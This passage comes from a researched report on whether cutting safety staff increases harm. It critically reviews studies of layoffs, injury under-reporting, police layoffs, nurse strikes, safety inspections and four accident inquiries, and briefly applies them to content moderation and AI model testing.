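| Outpatient visits for mental health | 28.7 | +10 | +3 to +17 |
| Prescriptions related to mental health | 144.7 | +14 | −0.6 to +27 |

Six fewer injuries is a fall of 16 percent from the average for all the plants, or a rate ratio of about 0.84. The interval runs from a fall of 35 percent to a rise of 3 percent. The paper at one point calls the fall statistically significant, but a change whose interval includes zero is usually considered not significant. The upper end of the interval is more informative, because it suggests that a substantial rise in recorded injuries is unlikely. However, the real uncertainty is probably wider than the interval, because the layoff group had only eight plants.

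Shorter hours could explain the fall in injuries. The study counts injuries per worker, not per hour, so if survivors worked 16 percent fewer hours in the layoff quarter than they otherwise would have, their hourly injury rate did not fall. That is quite possible in 2009, because the plants that laid people off may well have had fewer orders than the comparison plants. If survivors instead worked overtime to cover for absent colleagues, the hourly rate fell by more than 16 percent.

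Selective layoffs are a less likely explanation, because Elser and colleagues followed the same individuals in both periods. If managers had laid off the workers who had the most accidents, the more careful workers who remained would have been careful the year before as well. Selection could even hide a fall in injuries. If managers dismissed people because they had been hurt the previous year, the remaining workers' earlier record would look unusually clean and their later one worse by comparison. The study excluded anyone who was not actively employed for the whole quarter, so it may have missed a few people whose injuries were bad enough to end their employment.

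The researchers discuss two remaining explanations. Workers may have become extremely careful, or they may have been hurt at least as often as before and not reported it. In the medical records, the share of workers with an opioid prescription rose by 1.6 percentage points during layoffs (interval 0.5 to 2.7), which is some evidence that workers were treating injuries they had not reported. They may also have been stocking up before they lost their health insurance, or treating distress. The researchers could not tell these apart.

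If fear had kept workers from reporting injuries, reports of minor injuries should have fallen most, because those are easier to hide. The researchers compared injuries that needed only first aid with the more serious ones that US law requires firms to record, and found no clear difference. But injuries were so rare that the researchers could have missed a real difference.

The study also covers only the quarter in which each layoff happened. Survivors' health in Upper Austria kept worsening for six quarters, and the gradual loss of safety margin that Rasmussen describes could take years. The aluminium plant data are therefore decent evidence against an immediate jump in recorded injuries, but they provide almost no evidence about what happened later.

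### Accidents that workers don't report

Injury reporting would not have to drop by an extraordinary amount to reverse the aluminium result. Even if true injuries rose by 20 percent, recorded injuries would fall by 16 percent if the share that workers reported dropped from 70 percent to 49 percent.

Surveys have found larger differences between firms. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a study of a Korean semiconductor company, cites earlier work by Probst and others on safety climate. In that work, 47 percent of the injuries that should have been recorded were missing where the climate was good, and 81 percent were missing where it was poor. If a single firm went from the good climate to the poor one, the share of injuries it recorded would fall from 53 to 19 percent, and its true injuries could almost triple without any increase in its records.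 That is an extreme case, and the firms compared also differed in other ways, but it shows that a flat injury log may be weak evidence that injuries have not risen.

Job insecurity seems to have a similar effect. Probst, Barbaranelli and Petitta (2013), in *The relationship between job insecurity and accident under-reporting*, asked 786 employees of 24 US organisations and 563 employees of 20 Italian ones how many accidents they had had in a year and how many they had reported. The two numbers were close among workers who felt secure, but the gap widened as insecurity increased in both countries. Insecure workers were also more likely to have had an accident. Company records would therefore understate the difference in accidents between secure and insecure workers, and might reverse it.

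Workers who felt insecure may have remembered their accidents differently, and people's unaided recall of accidents is not very reliable. *Comparing recall vs. recognition measures of accident under-reporting* describes a later check with 440 workers in the United States and 592 in Italy. The researchers compared free recall with a method that prompts memory and found that under-reporting was related to job insecurity with both, so the link is less likely to come from how they asked the question.

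In *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a 2023 systematic review, twelve studies gave fear as a reason workers didn't report injuries or illnesses. Workers were afraid of losing their jobs, missing promotion or being seen as complainers. *Psychosocial safety climate, emotional exhaustion, and work injuries in healthcare workplaces* linked a survey of 214 hospital employees to the hospital's injury register and found that the two agreed only 36 percent of the time. Emotional exhaustion was the strongest predictor of under-reporting. Workers who remain after layoffs tend to be more tired, so some may leave accidents unreported because they don't have the energy for the paperwork.

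Deaths are hard to hide, so comparing them with non-fatal accidents can reveal under-reporting. *Workplace Accidents and Workplace Safety (2017)* makes this comparison for 15 EU countries from 1995 to 2012, and concludes that workers were less likely to report a non-fatal accident when unemployment was high. Part of the apparent improvement in safety during a recession is therefore due to under-reporting.

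Deaths can also show whether work really becomes more dangerous. *Higher unemployment and higher work-related traumatic fatality* found that deaths at work in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan rose with unemployment between 2007 and 2018. One explanation the paper offers is that workers who fear for their jobs are less willing to point out hazards. But it acknowledges that most studies find the opposite, with deaths falling in downturns. A province's unemployment rate is also a crude measure of layoffs at any particular firm.

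The evidence that job insecurity suppresses incident reporting is stronger than the evidence that it causes accidents. The evidence on reporting comes from several countries and methods and mostly agrees. The evidence on accidents relies heavily on what workers say about themselves, and the one study here that compared injury records before and during layoffs found that recorded injuries fell slightly. If few incidents are logged after a layoff, an outsider therefore can't assume that serious ones went unreported.

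### From injured workers to harmed users

All of this research examines how general layoffs affect the workers who stay. On a platform or at an AI laboratory, the people at risk are mostly users and bystanders, so workers have less personal incentive to be careful. An aluminium plant worker who skips a check may lose a hand, whereas a moderator who skips one faces no consequences unless somebody notices, and may even look more productive. The extra vigilance that might explain the fall in injuries at the aluminium plants is therefore less likely among moderators, while the hurried, lower-quality work in Probst's experiment seems more likely.

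Harm to users is also harder for staff to detect than their own injuries. Injured workers know that they are hurt, even if they tell nobody, but an engineer whose product helps a stranger commit fraud may never find out. Injury surveys can recover unreported accidents by asking the workers, while a survey of a firm's remaining staff would recover only the harm to users that they had noticed.

These studies also don't measure what safety staff contribute. The aluminium study, for example, defined layoffs by the number of hourly workers, so it would have classified a plant the same way whether the plant kept all its salaried safety specialists or lost them all. The results are relevant to how fear and resentment affect the workers who remain, which is probably part of what happens after a company cuts its safety team. They can't show how much protection is lost with the team, which natural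 experiments on guards and inspectors come closer to measuring.

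## Natural experiments in which protective staff were removed or added

Police officers, nurses and safety inspectors work to prevent harm. When a city runs out of money or a union calls a strike, for example, the number of them at work changes, which creates a natural experiment. In the studies so far, harm usually rose when protective staff left and fell when they arrived, but the effects were often modest, and some of the larger studies found little or no effect.

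### Police layoffs in Newark

At the end of November 2010, Newark, New Jersey, laid off 167 police officers, leaving 1,098, according to Police Magazine's *Newark PD Loses 167 Officers To Layoffs* (2010). The city was trying to close an $83 million budget gap. Jersey City, which has the state's other large police force, avoided layoffs by giving its officers a smaller raise and making them pay more for prescriptions.

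The criminologist Eric Piza and his co-author Vijay Chillar compared monthly crime counts in the two cities from 2006 to 2015. Newark had about 110 more violent crimes and 100 more property crimes a month than expected without the layoffs, according to *Sudden police layoffs in one US city associated with increases in crime* (2021). Both increases were statistically significant. Earlier studies of police forces that shrank gradually had found smaller effects.

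Crime seems to have risen soon after the layoffs. A briefing paper from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, cites an Associated Press report that murders in Newark rose 65 percent in the first four months of 2011. This is weak evidence by itself, because the number of murders in one city is small enough to vary a lot by chance. In Piza and Chillar's data, the increases in overall and violent crime grew each year.

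The cause of that growth is unclear. The remaining officers may have given up prevention work, with effects that built up slowly. But Newark also lost officers to attrition between 2012 and 2015 and hired nobody, while Jersey City added officers. The later years of the comparison therefore reflect a staffing gap that began with the 2010 layoffs and then widened.

The main weakness is that the study compares only one city that had layoffs with one that didn't, and a city with a large budget deficit may well have been cutting other services too. The two cities had similar crime trends before the layoffs, but as Piza and Chillar acknowledge, nobody can know whether the trends would have stayed similar without them.

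Fewer police officers may also record a smaller share of crimes, in which case the true increase was larger than the recorded one. This is probably a minor problem for robbery and burglary, because victims usually report those themselves.

Newark dismissed nearly every officer it had hired since 2006. These were its least experienced officers, so the department kept most of its institutional knowledge, and the extra crime probably resulted more from having fewer officers on duty than from losing knowledge. A technology firm that laid off the same number of people, but chose its most expensive safety researchers, would lose more knowledge.

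Most other police studies found effects in the same direction. Moskos's *Police books, articles, and research* quotes a study of a police strike in the Brazilian state of Ceará, during which homicides rose by 110 to 250 percent. Vital City's *Weighing the impacts of policing* describes a study of 242 large US cities over 38 years, which found that hiring 10 to 17 officers prevents one homicide on average.

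Results for smaller changes are mixed. In the six years after Newark opened a police substation in a business district, car thefts fell more there than in a comparison area, but thefts from cars and aggravated assaults did not, according to the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions.

### Nurses on strike

When nurses strike, a hospital can lose a large share of its nursing staff in a day and get them back a few weeks later. In *Do Strikes Kill?*, Gruber and Kleiner (2010) studied 50 nurse strikes, with a median length of 19 days, at 43 hospitals in New York State between 1983 and 2004. They compared patients admitted during a strike with patients admitted to the same hospital at other times that year, and subtracted any change at other hospitals in the region.

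On average, 1.86 percent of patients died in hospital within ten days of admission. The rate was 0.36 percentage points higher among patients admitted during a strike, an increase of 19.4 percent. The paper's standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 32 percent. Gruber and Kleiner estimate that the strikes caused 138 deaths among 38,228 patients. Patients admitted during a strike were also 6.5 percent more likely to be readmitted within 30 days, though this figure comes from only 14 strikes. In the final version, published in 2012, the increases are 18.3 percent for deaths and 5.7 percent for readmissions.

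The effect was immediate and brief. Death rates were not rising in the 20 days before a strike, so it is unlikely that nurses walked out because care was already getting worse. Patients admitted in the first five days after a strike may still have been at higher risk, but the increase did not last beyond that.

Hospitals admitted about a quarter fewer patients during strikes, but the patients they did admit were about as old and as ill as usual. If healthier patients had stayed away, the death rate would have risen even if care had not worsened. If those patients had gone to nearby hospitals instead, death rates there should have fallen, but they did not. Deaths rose most among patients whose conditions require a lot of nursing, and hardly at all among the rest.

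Thirteen of the hospitals reportedly hired replacement nurses. Admissions at these hospitals barely changed, yet the death rate rose by 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.35 at the others. The replacements apparently did little to protect patients, perhaps because they didn't know the hospitals. During a 17-day strike at Central Suffolk Hospital in 1999, union members said they had heard from state inspectors that the replacements had made six medication errors, and that the hospital had sent four replacements home for incompetence. Managers said care was normal, but a spokeswoman later acknowledged that working with replacements was different from working with people who had been there for years.

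This is some of the better evidence that institutional knowledge matters as well as headcount. It isn't conclusive, because the hospitals may have hired too few replacements, and a bitter strike could disrupt the work of other hospital staff.

In a later review, *The impact of health care strikes on patient mortality*, Essex, Weldon and colleagues combined 14 studies of deaths in hospital, including Gruber and Kleiner's, and found no overall effect of strikes. The pooled rate ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.31. They concluded that health workers can strike without endangering patients' lives.

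That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. The interval includes a 31 percent increase in deaths as well as a 37 percent decrease, so it is compatible with what Gruber and Kleiner found. Essex and colleagues themselves rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. The studies' results also varied so much that their average means little.

Some strikes might do no harm because senior colleagues can cover for the strikers. Most of the strikes in the review were by doctors, often junior ones. When junior doctors at a Barcelona hospital struck for nine days in 1999, more experienced doctors staffed the emergency department, and the death rate did not change significantly. During the 2016 strikes in England, hospitals cancelled most outpatient clinics and senior doctors looked after the wards.

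After a layoff, a technology firm could protect its users in the same way, by having senior people drop other work to cover the gap. But hospital staff know that a strike will end, whereas the extra work after a layoff may be permanent.

Deaths are also a crude measure, because strikes might harm patients without killing them. PSL Hub's *The impact of strike action on patient morbidity* (2022) summarizes a review of 15 studies of illness during strikes. Most of the studies found neutral or mixed effects, three found that patients did slightly worse, and one found that they did slightly better.

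### Nurses with more patients

A hospital that needs to save money is more likely to give each nurse an extra patient or two than to cut most of its nurses at once. *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2014) covers this kind of difference among 422,730 surgical patients at 300 hospitals. The researchers worked out how many patients each nurse had by surveying nurses about their last shift.

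Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7 percent higher odds of a patient dying in hospital within 30 days (odds ratio 1.068, interval 1.031 to 1.106). Because only 1.3 percent of patients died, the odds ratio is nearly the same as a rate ratio. If the relationship is causal, a hospital that cut a fifth of its nurses, going from 8 patients per nurse to 10, would have about 14 percent more deaths (1.068 × 1.068 = 1.14).

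Aiken and colleagues compared different hospitals and did not follow any of them through a change in staffing, so their study is not a natural experiment. Their result also depends heavily on statistical adjustment. When they adjusted only for differences between countries, the odds ratio was 1.005 (interval 0.965 to 1.046), which is essentially no relationship. The 7 percent appeared after they also adjusted for the patients' illnesses, the type of surgery, the nurses' education and several features of the hospital.

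The adjustment may well be right, because a raw comparison would hide the benefit of having more nurses if the best-staffed hospitals take the sickest patients. But readers have to trust that the researchers adjusted for the right things. Many of the deaths also came before the shifts that the nurses described, since the deaths occurred between 2007 and 2009 and the survey took place in 2009 and 2010.

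Several other studies have found a similar relationship. *The impact of nurse staffing levels and nurse's education on patient mortality* followed individual Belgian wards over time and confirmed the link between staffing and deaths. *Registered nurse, healthcare support worker, medical staffing levels and mortality* (Griffiths, Ball and colleagues, 2016) found higher mortality among medical patients at English hospital trusts with more occupied beds per nurse. A meta-analysis cited in *In‐hospital mortality as the side effect of missed care* estimated 9 to 16 percent fewer deaths for each additional nurse post. Chance is unlikely to explain this agreement, but most of these studies compare hospitals in similar ways and could share the same bias.

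### Random safety inspections

Few people would agree to have protection taken away at random, so it is easier to study the effect of adding it. California's workplace safety regulator randomly selects some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces selected this way with 409 similar ones that were not. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent relative to the others, with an interval from 2.1 to 17.7 percent. The cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The reductions cover the four years after an inspection, according to The Safety Mag.

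The study's comparison was not fully randomized. The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator had randomly selected firms, according to *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the US Department of Labor's review of the study, so they chose comparison firms by matching on industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms to visit. The inspected and comparison firms had similar injury trends beforehand, and the department rated the causal evidence "moderate".

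The same three researchers later studied a larger federal programme in which OSHA, the federal regulator, used a real lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect. The study covered 13,251 workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that serious injuries fell by 3 percent among the chosen workplaces over the year of the inspection and the next three. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The implied 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 percent to roughly no change.

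The 3 percent figure understates the effect of an inspection, because only about 80 percent of the chosen workplaces had one, and 24 percent of the others had one within the next three years. Dividing 3 percent by the difference of 56 percentage points gives an effect of roughly 5 percent per inspection. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports an effect of 9 percent, or 2.4 serious injuries per inspection over five years. The longer period and other choices in the analysis presumably account for the rest of the gap. The 3 percent figure is a more trustworthy test of whether inspections work, because the researchers had committed to that analysis in advance.

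Under the federal programme, OSHA inspected workplaces much more often if their injury rate was above a cutoff. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below that cutoff. They estimated that an inspection prevented 1.6 serious cases per 100 full-time workers. The effect was clearest in manufacturing and weaker in health services (Maxwell School, *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, 2019), possibly because an inspector can easily see a missing guard on a machine but not how a nurse lifts patients at night.

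Protective work is also much more useful in some places than in others. Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by visiting the workplaces where inspections would help most. A firm that knew which of its safety checks prevented the fewest incidents could therefore cut those and lose less protection than the averages suggest.

### Money trouble and worker turnover

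Two management studies cover financial pressure and the departure of ordinary workers. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that injury rates rose with a firm's debt and after it lost cash flow, and fell when it received more cash.

Badly managed firms may have both more debt and more accidents, which could explain the link between the two. The effect of extra cash is harder to explain by bad management. If the finding is right, financial trouble is a confounder, and studies that compare struggling firms that cut staff with healthy firms that did not will tend to exaggerate the harm from the cuts. But financial trouble doesn't always show up in injury records. At the aluminium plants, recorded injuries fell during layoffs.

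*The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* (Moon, Loyalka and colleagues, 2022) matched staff turnover on a phone manufacturer's assembly lines with later failures among nearly 50 million phones. Phones made in the weeks just after payday, when workers often quit, were 10.2 percent more likely to fail in customers' hands than phones made just before payday, when few people quit. Other things may also change after payday, such as attendance, but lines with higher turnover also produced 2 to 3 percent more failures in other weeks.

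The phones had evidently passed the factory's own checks, and some failed years later, so nobody looking at the factory's output that week would have noticed the problem.

Gruber and Kleiner describe a more extreme example from a tyre plant that had a long strike in the mid-1990s. Tyres made there during the dispute were ten times as likely to be defective. The plant made relatively few defective tyres while it relied heavily on replacement workers, and defects increased when replacements and returning strikers worked together. In this case, conflict among the workers seems to have done more damage than inexperience.

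### How large the effects are

In the table, a rate ratio above 1 means more harm. The table omits the studies of debt and of injury-rate cutoffs because they did not produce a comparable ratio.

| Change | Outcome | Rate ratio (95% interval) | When the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newark laid off 13% of its police (Piza and Chillar) | Recorded crime | No ratio; 210 more crimes a month | Probably within months, then growing |
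| Police strike in Ceará (Moskos) | Homicides | 2.1 to 3.5 (range of estimates) | During the strike |
| Nurse strikes in New York (Gruber and Kleiner) | Deaths within ten days | 1.19 (1.07–1.32) | During the strike |
| Health care strikes worldwide (Essex and colleagues) | Deaths in hospital | 0.91 (0.63–1.31) | No clear effect |
| One more patient per nurse (Aiken and colleagues) | Deaths after surgery | 1.07 (1.03–1.11) | Unknown; hospitals compared once |
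| Inspections in California (Levine and colleagues) | Injuries | 0.91 (0.82–0.98) | Within four years |
| Selection for federal inspection (Arnold Ventures) | Serious injuries | 0.97 (about 0.94–1.00) | Within four years, if at all |
| High-turnover weeks at a phone factory (Moon and colleagues) | Phone failures | 1.10 | Up to years later |

The staffing changes differ too much in size for an average of the ratios to be meaningful. A strike may remove most of a hospital's nurses, while going from 8 patients per nurse to 9 means losing about a tenth of them. The federal inspection study had the best design and found one of the smallest effects. Weaker designs often produce inflated estimates, so the true effects may be smaller than most of these ratios.

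The inspection results can't simply be reversed to predict the effect of a cut, because a firm that has already put guards on its machines will probably keep them after inspectors stop coming. If losing an inspection fully reversed the effect estimated in California, injuries would rise by about 10 percent, but the actual increase could be much smaller or take years to appear.

### Content review and AI model testing

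Content review is like nursing in that new cases arrive all day and a missed one can do harm within hours. The strike results suggest that incidents should increase almost immediately if a platform loses many reviewers, and fall again if they return. Researchers can look for this pattern in cases such as 2020, when platforms sent moderators home.

Spammers and fraudsters may well become more active when they learn that a platform has cut its moderators. In this respect content review is closer to policing than to nursing, since patients do not become more ill because they hear that a hospital is short of nurses. The effect of a cut could then grow for months as more spammers and fraudsters find out, even if staffing stays at its new level. Newark's rising crime fits this pattern, although the city's continuing loss of officers could also explain it.

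Testing an AI model before release is more like workplace inspections and phone assembly. Testers have limited time to examine a model, and a flaw they miss may not cause harm until months later, when many people are using it.

Researchers could detect delayed harm in factories because they had data on thousands of workplaces and millions of phones, whereas an AI laboratory releases only a few models a year. The strike study included about 850 deaths among patients admitted during strikes, yet its estimate of the increase still ranged from 7 to 32 percent. A laboratory with five serious incidents a year would take about 170 years to have that many.

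## Accident investigations that examined staff cuts

When accidents are too rare to compare statistically, investigators can still study a single one in detail. They read internal emails, interview managers and examine the wreckage, and can sometimes trace how a staff cut led to a disaster. Four official inquiries looked closely at cuts: those into the losses of two space shuttles, an explosion at a Texas oil refinery and an outbreak of disease from tap water in Ontario. All four concluded that cuts had weakened safety work, but none treated the cuts as the only cause.

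### Challenger

In January 1986, rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one of *Challenger*'s booster rockets, and all seven people on board died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident titled a chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program" because no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference about the launch, held the day before it.

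NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" in late 1982, a little over three years before the Challenger accident. Its managers apparently thought that routine flights would need less safety work. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, the number of safety staff fell as flights became more frequent. The Rogers Commission does not say how large this cut was, but it describes the remaining staff at headquarters. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25 percent of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10 percent.

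The shortage of safety staff left fewer people to notice increasingly frequent damage to the shuttle's O-rings, though it did not cause that damage. In the first nine shuttle flights, engineers found damage or a gas leak at the O-ring joints only once. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was *Challenger*'s last, they found it on more than half. Nobody had assembled the data properly. Marshall's director of quality said afterwards that his staff had the data, and that if they had done so the trend "just jumps off the page". The damage probably became more common because technicians had doubled the pressure in a leak test, which blew holes in the putty protecting the seals.

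The commission found that the shrinking workforce at Marshall had "adversely affected mission safety". But it traced the problem to the faulty design of the joint, and it criticised parts of the safety programme that had little to do with headcount. Safety offices reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check. In 1983, a director of safety also proposed that NASA stop requiring project offices to tell the managers above them about flight safety problems and trends, and NASA did so. A larger safety staff would have worked under the same rules. The commission concluded only that the accident "might have been avoided" if the safety programme had worked properly.

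### Columbia

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way home on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts, after a piece of insulating foam hit its left wing during launch. The staff cuts before this accident are much better documented than those before the loss of *Challenger* in 1986. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the shuttle workforce, most of whom worked for contractors, fell by 42 percent between 1993 and 2002, from 30,091 to 17,462. NASA's own staff on the programme fell by 55 percent, from 3,781 to 1,718.

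Most of the workers NASA cut before the Columbia accident were not safety staff, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives no separate total for those who were. The board reports that NASA eliminated safety posts, cut mandatory inspection points by more than half, and in 1996 signed a contract that gave a private company much of the responsibility for safety. The accident came about ten years after the reductions began, six years after that contract, and three years after NASA decided it had cut too far and started hiring again.

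The shuttle was also flying less, with 37 flights in the fiscal years 1993 to 1997 and 23 in the next five, according to the board's figures. The number of workers per flight therefore rose by about 15 percent, and the 42 percent figure exaggerates how much attention each launch lost. The cuts could still have done harm, because an ageing fleet needs a lot of maintenance even if it rarely flies.

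Experts at the time disagreed about how dangerous the cuts were. A 1994 review found that the savings had come mainly from efficiencies and had not significantly affected the programme. NASA's outside safety panel was similarly reassuring about the new contract in 1996. But José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton in 1995 that NASA was about to remove the double checks that prevented catastrophic errors. In 2000, after two close calls on one flight, another review team warned that some technical areas were "one-deep", meaning that only one person could cover them.

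Foam had been hitting space shuttles for 22 years before the *Columbia* accident, and managers had come to think of it as a maintenance problem. Engineers assessing the damage during *Columbia*'s flight wanted pictures of the wing, but managers decided that none were needed, and the safety staff did not object. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that years of cuts and outsourcing had left NASA without enough people with the hands-on experience to provide real oversight. It also noted that safety offices still got much of their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee, which may have kept them quiet however many people they had.

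The board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Scarce resources were one of the organisational causes it listed, along with schedule pressure, overconfidence and design compromises from decades earlier. The missing inspections are the clearest example of a cut to safety work, but they probably had little to do with the accident. The board put the details in a chapter on topics that "in the end, were not directly related to the cause of this accident".

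### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for over three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. In *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, traces the disaster to budget decisions in the 1990s.

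BP acquired the Texas City refinery in 1999 when it merged with Amoco, and told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25 percent. Texas City cut them by 23 percent in a year. The refinery merged two control-room jobs into one. Between 1998 and 2004, BP reduced its training staff in the area from 28 to 8. It also broke up the central group that had set Amoco's standards for process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical leaks. Its executives ordered a 25 percent cut in capital spending for 2005.

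Six years after the first of these cuts, one operator was running three units from the control room. BP had estimated that running all three took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in normal conditions. Restarting a unit falls outside normal conditions, and an earlier study had found that an operator's workload more than doubles when a plant is running abnormally. This operator had worked 29 days in a row. His supervisor left that morning for a family emergency, and nobody who knew the unit took over. BP had never trained the operator in the hazards of overfilling a tower, and it had replaced much of its classroom teaching with computer courses to save money.

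A second operator might well have noticed that liquid was going into the tower and not coming out. But the equipment was also in very poor condition. The level gauge read about 8 feet and falling when the liquid was 158 feet deep, and a backup alarm failed. The vent stack, a 1950s design, had no flare to burn off escaping vapour. BP engineers had proposed adding one in 2002, but managers chose a cheaper option. Everyone who died was in or near temporary trailers BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the vent system. With better equipment or a safer place for the trailers, the overworked operator's mistake might not have killed anyone.

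The Chemical Safety Board put cost-cutting, underinvestment and production pressure at the top of its organisational findings, but it did not try to separate the effect of fewer staff from that of worn-out equipment. BP disagreed with the emphasis, and its final report called its staff's failure to follow procedures a critical factor, according to EHS Today's *BP: Final Report Confirms that Personnel Failures Sparked Texas City Tragedy* (2005). A BP spokesman later told EHS Today that the company had not identified budget decisions as a root cause. Both accounts describe the same overfilled tower, but the weight given to staffing depends partly on how far back investigators trace the causes, and a company has an obvious reason to stop at errors made by control-room staff.

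The injury rate at Texas City was a poor indicator of the risk of a major accident. It was very low, and BP's managers took this as a sign that the refinery was safe. A researcher who repeated the aluminium-plant study there, comparing recorded injuries before and after the 1999 cuts, could easily have found no harm. Leaks were a better indicator. An internal study in 2002 counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and warned of a major accident.

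### Walkerton

In Walkerton, Ontario, the cuts were at the regulator. In May 2000, bacteria from cattle manure got into one of the town's wells, killing seven people and making more than 2,300 ill. Justice Dennis O'Connor, who led the Walkerton Inquiry, reported in 2002 that the province had cut its environment ministry's annual budget by more than $200 million and its staff by more than 750. Most of the cuts came two to four years before the outbreak. The cabinet had approved them despite warnings that they could endanger public health.

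To save money, the government stopped testing towns' water in its own laboratories in 1996, and towns turned to private ones. The government did not require the private laboratories to report dangerous results to health officials. When one of them found contamination in Walkerton, it told only the town's water utility, whose manager concealed the result. O'Connor's most definite finding was that with a reporting rule, residents would have been told to boil their water at least two days earlier, which would have prevented hundreds of illnesses.

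O'Connor was more cautious about the ministry's inspectors. The well lacked the monitors it needed, which would have detected the contamination at once, and its operators had for years used too little chlorine and falsified their records. O'Connor found that the cuts made the ministry "less likely" to notice either problem. However, the ministry had approved the well in 1978 without requiring such monitors, and its inspectors had missed the operators' bad practices before the cuts, so more inspectors might have missed them again.

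### Why four disasters can't give a rate

All four inquiries were set up in response to serious accidents. Commissions don't investigate organisations that cut safety staff and had no accident, so we can't work out from inquiries how often cuts lead to accidents. Researchers call this problem selection on the outcome.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 chemical plants cut their safety staff, and over the next decade 1 percent of plants have a major accident whether or not they made cuts. There would be about ten accidents, six of them at plants that cut staff. Investigators at those six could probably find overworked people and ignored warnings, and might reasonably conclude that the cuts contributed. They would not visit the 594 plants that cut staff without an accident, so they would not see that the cuts had left the risk unchanged.

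*Columbia*, too, might have been lost without the cuts. In 1989, before the cuts, a US government office estimated that each shuttle flight had a 97 to 99 percent chance of success. NASA flew 88 missions from its return to flight in 1988 through *Columbia*'s last. Even at 99 percent, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 88 flights is 59 percent (1 − 0.99^88), and at 97 percent it is 93 percent. On those estimates, a disaster by 2003 was more likely than not even if the cuts had no effect. NASA lost one shuttle in the 25 flights up to and including *Challenger*'s last and one in the next 88, but two accidents are too few to show whether flying became safer.

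BP's refineries come closest to providing a comparison, because the head of one refinery thought the 25 percent cut was unsafe and refused to make all of it. Comparing leaks there with leaks at the refineries that complied might have shown something about the effect of the cuts, but investigators did not do this. An independent panel examined BP's five US refineries after the explosion and found serious process safety problems at all of them. Only Texas City had suffered a disaster on that scale, so these problems can evidently last for years without causing one.

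Investigators also know the outcome. José Garcia's letter looks prophetic because *Columbia* was lost. If the shuttle had landed safely, the reassuring reviews of 1994 and 1996 would look sensible. Large organisations nearly always have someone warning about staffing, and some of those people are wrong.

Inquiries are much better evidence of how a cut can do harm. In these cases, cuts did harm mostly by leaving fewer people to notice an existing danger, such as a damaged seal, a filling tower or a badly run well. The cases also suggest that the harm can take three to ten years to appear, which fits Rasmussen's idea of a slowly shrinking safety margin.

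### Rules that make firms assess a cut first

Some hazardous industries now check a reorganisation for danger before it goes ahead, as they would a new piece of equipment. British nuclear sites have the strictest rules. Condition 36 of their operating licence requires an operator to keep enough money and staff to run the site safely, and to control any change to its organisation or resources that could affect safety. Operators usually start from a "nuclear baseline", a record of the posts and skills the site needs. They must grade each proposed change by how much it matters for safety and explain in writing why it is safe. The regulator can ask to see this explanation and order the operator to halt the change.

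For other major-hazard sites, such as refineries and chemical works, Britain's Health and Safety Executive published guidance in 2003. It covers downsizing, mergers, the loss of key people and changes at head office as well as on site, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. An assessment along these lines has to answer four questions:

- What safety tasks do the affected people do now, including informal ones, and who will do each of them afterwards?
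- Will those people have the skills and the time, in an emergency as well as on a normal day?
- What could go wrong during the change itself, for example while experienced staff are leaving and their successors are still learning?
- What will managers monitor afterwards, and what will they do if safety gets worse?

At the time of the Texas City explosion, US rules required chemical plants to review changes to equipment, chemicals and procedures, but not changes to staffing. In a 2002 survey, only 44 percent of chemical companies included organisational changes in their reviews. The US Chemical Safety Board called on regulators to make companies assess the safety effects of mergers, downsizing and budget cuts.

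Texas City also shows how such an assessment can fail. The refinery's policy required a review of staffing changes. Managers never reviewed the budget cuts as a whole, but they did review the merger of the two control-room jobs. That review, in 1999, recommended an extra operator whenever a unit started up or shut down. A second review in 2001, when the single operator took on a third unit, recommended the same. Five months before the explosion, an experienced supervisor emailed managers that the three units needed two operators. Managers never fully adopted the reviews' recommendation, and no regulator had the power to block the staffing change until they did.

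## Software defects and outages after engineers leave

Software companies' version-control systems log who wrote each line of code and when, which provides a partial record of what departed staff knew. Accident investigators have to work this out from emails and interviews. Researchers can match the log against a list of leavers, find the parts of a product whose developers have left, and check whether those parts fail more often.

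Most of the engineers in these studies were not safety staff. But much of the safety work at a platform or AI lab depends on software, such as classifiers and monitoring tools, and somebody has to understand that software to maintain it.

### Measuring who knows the code

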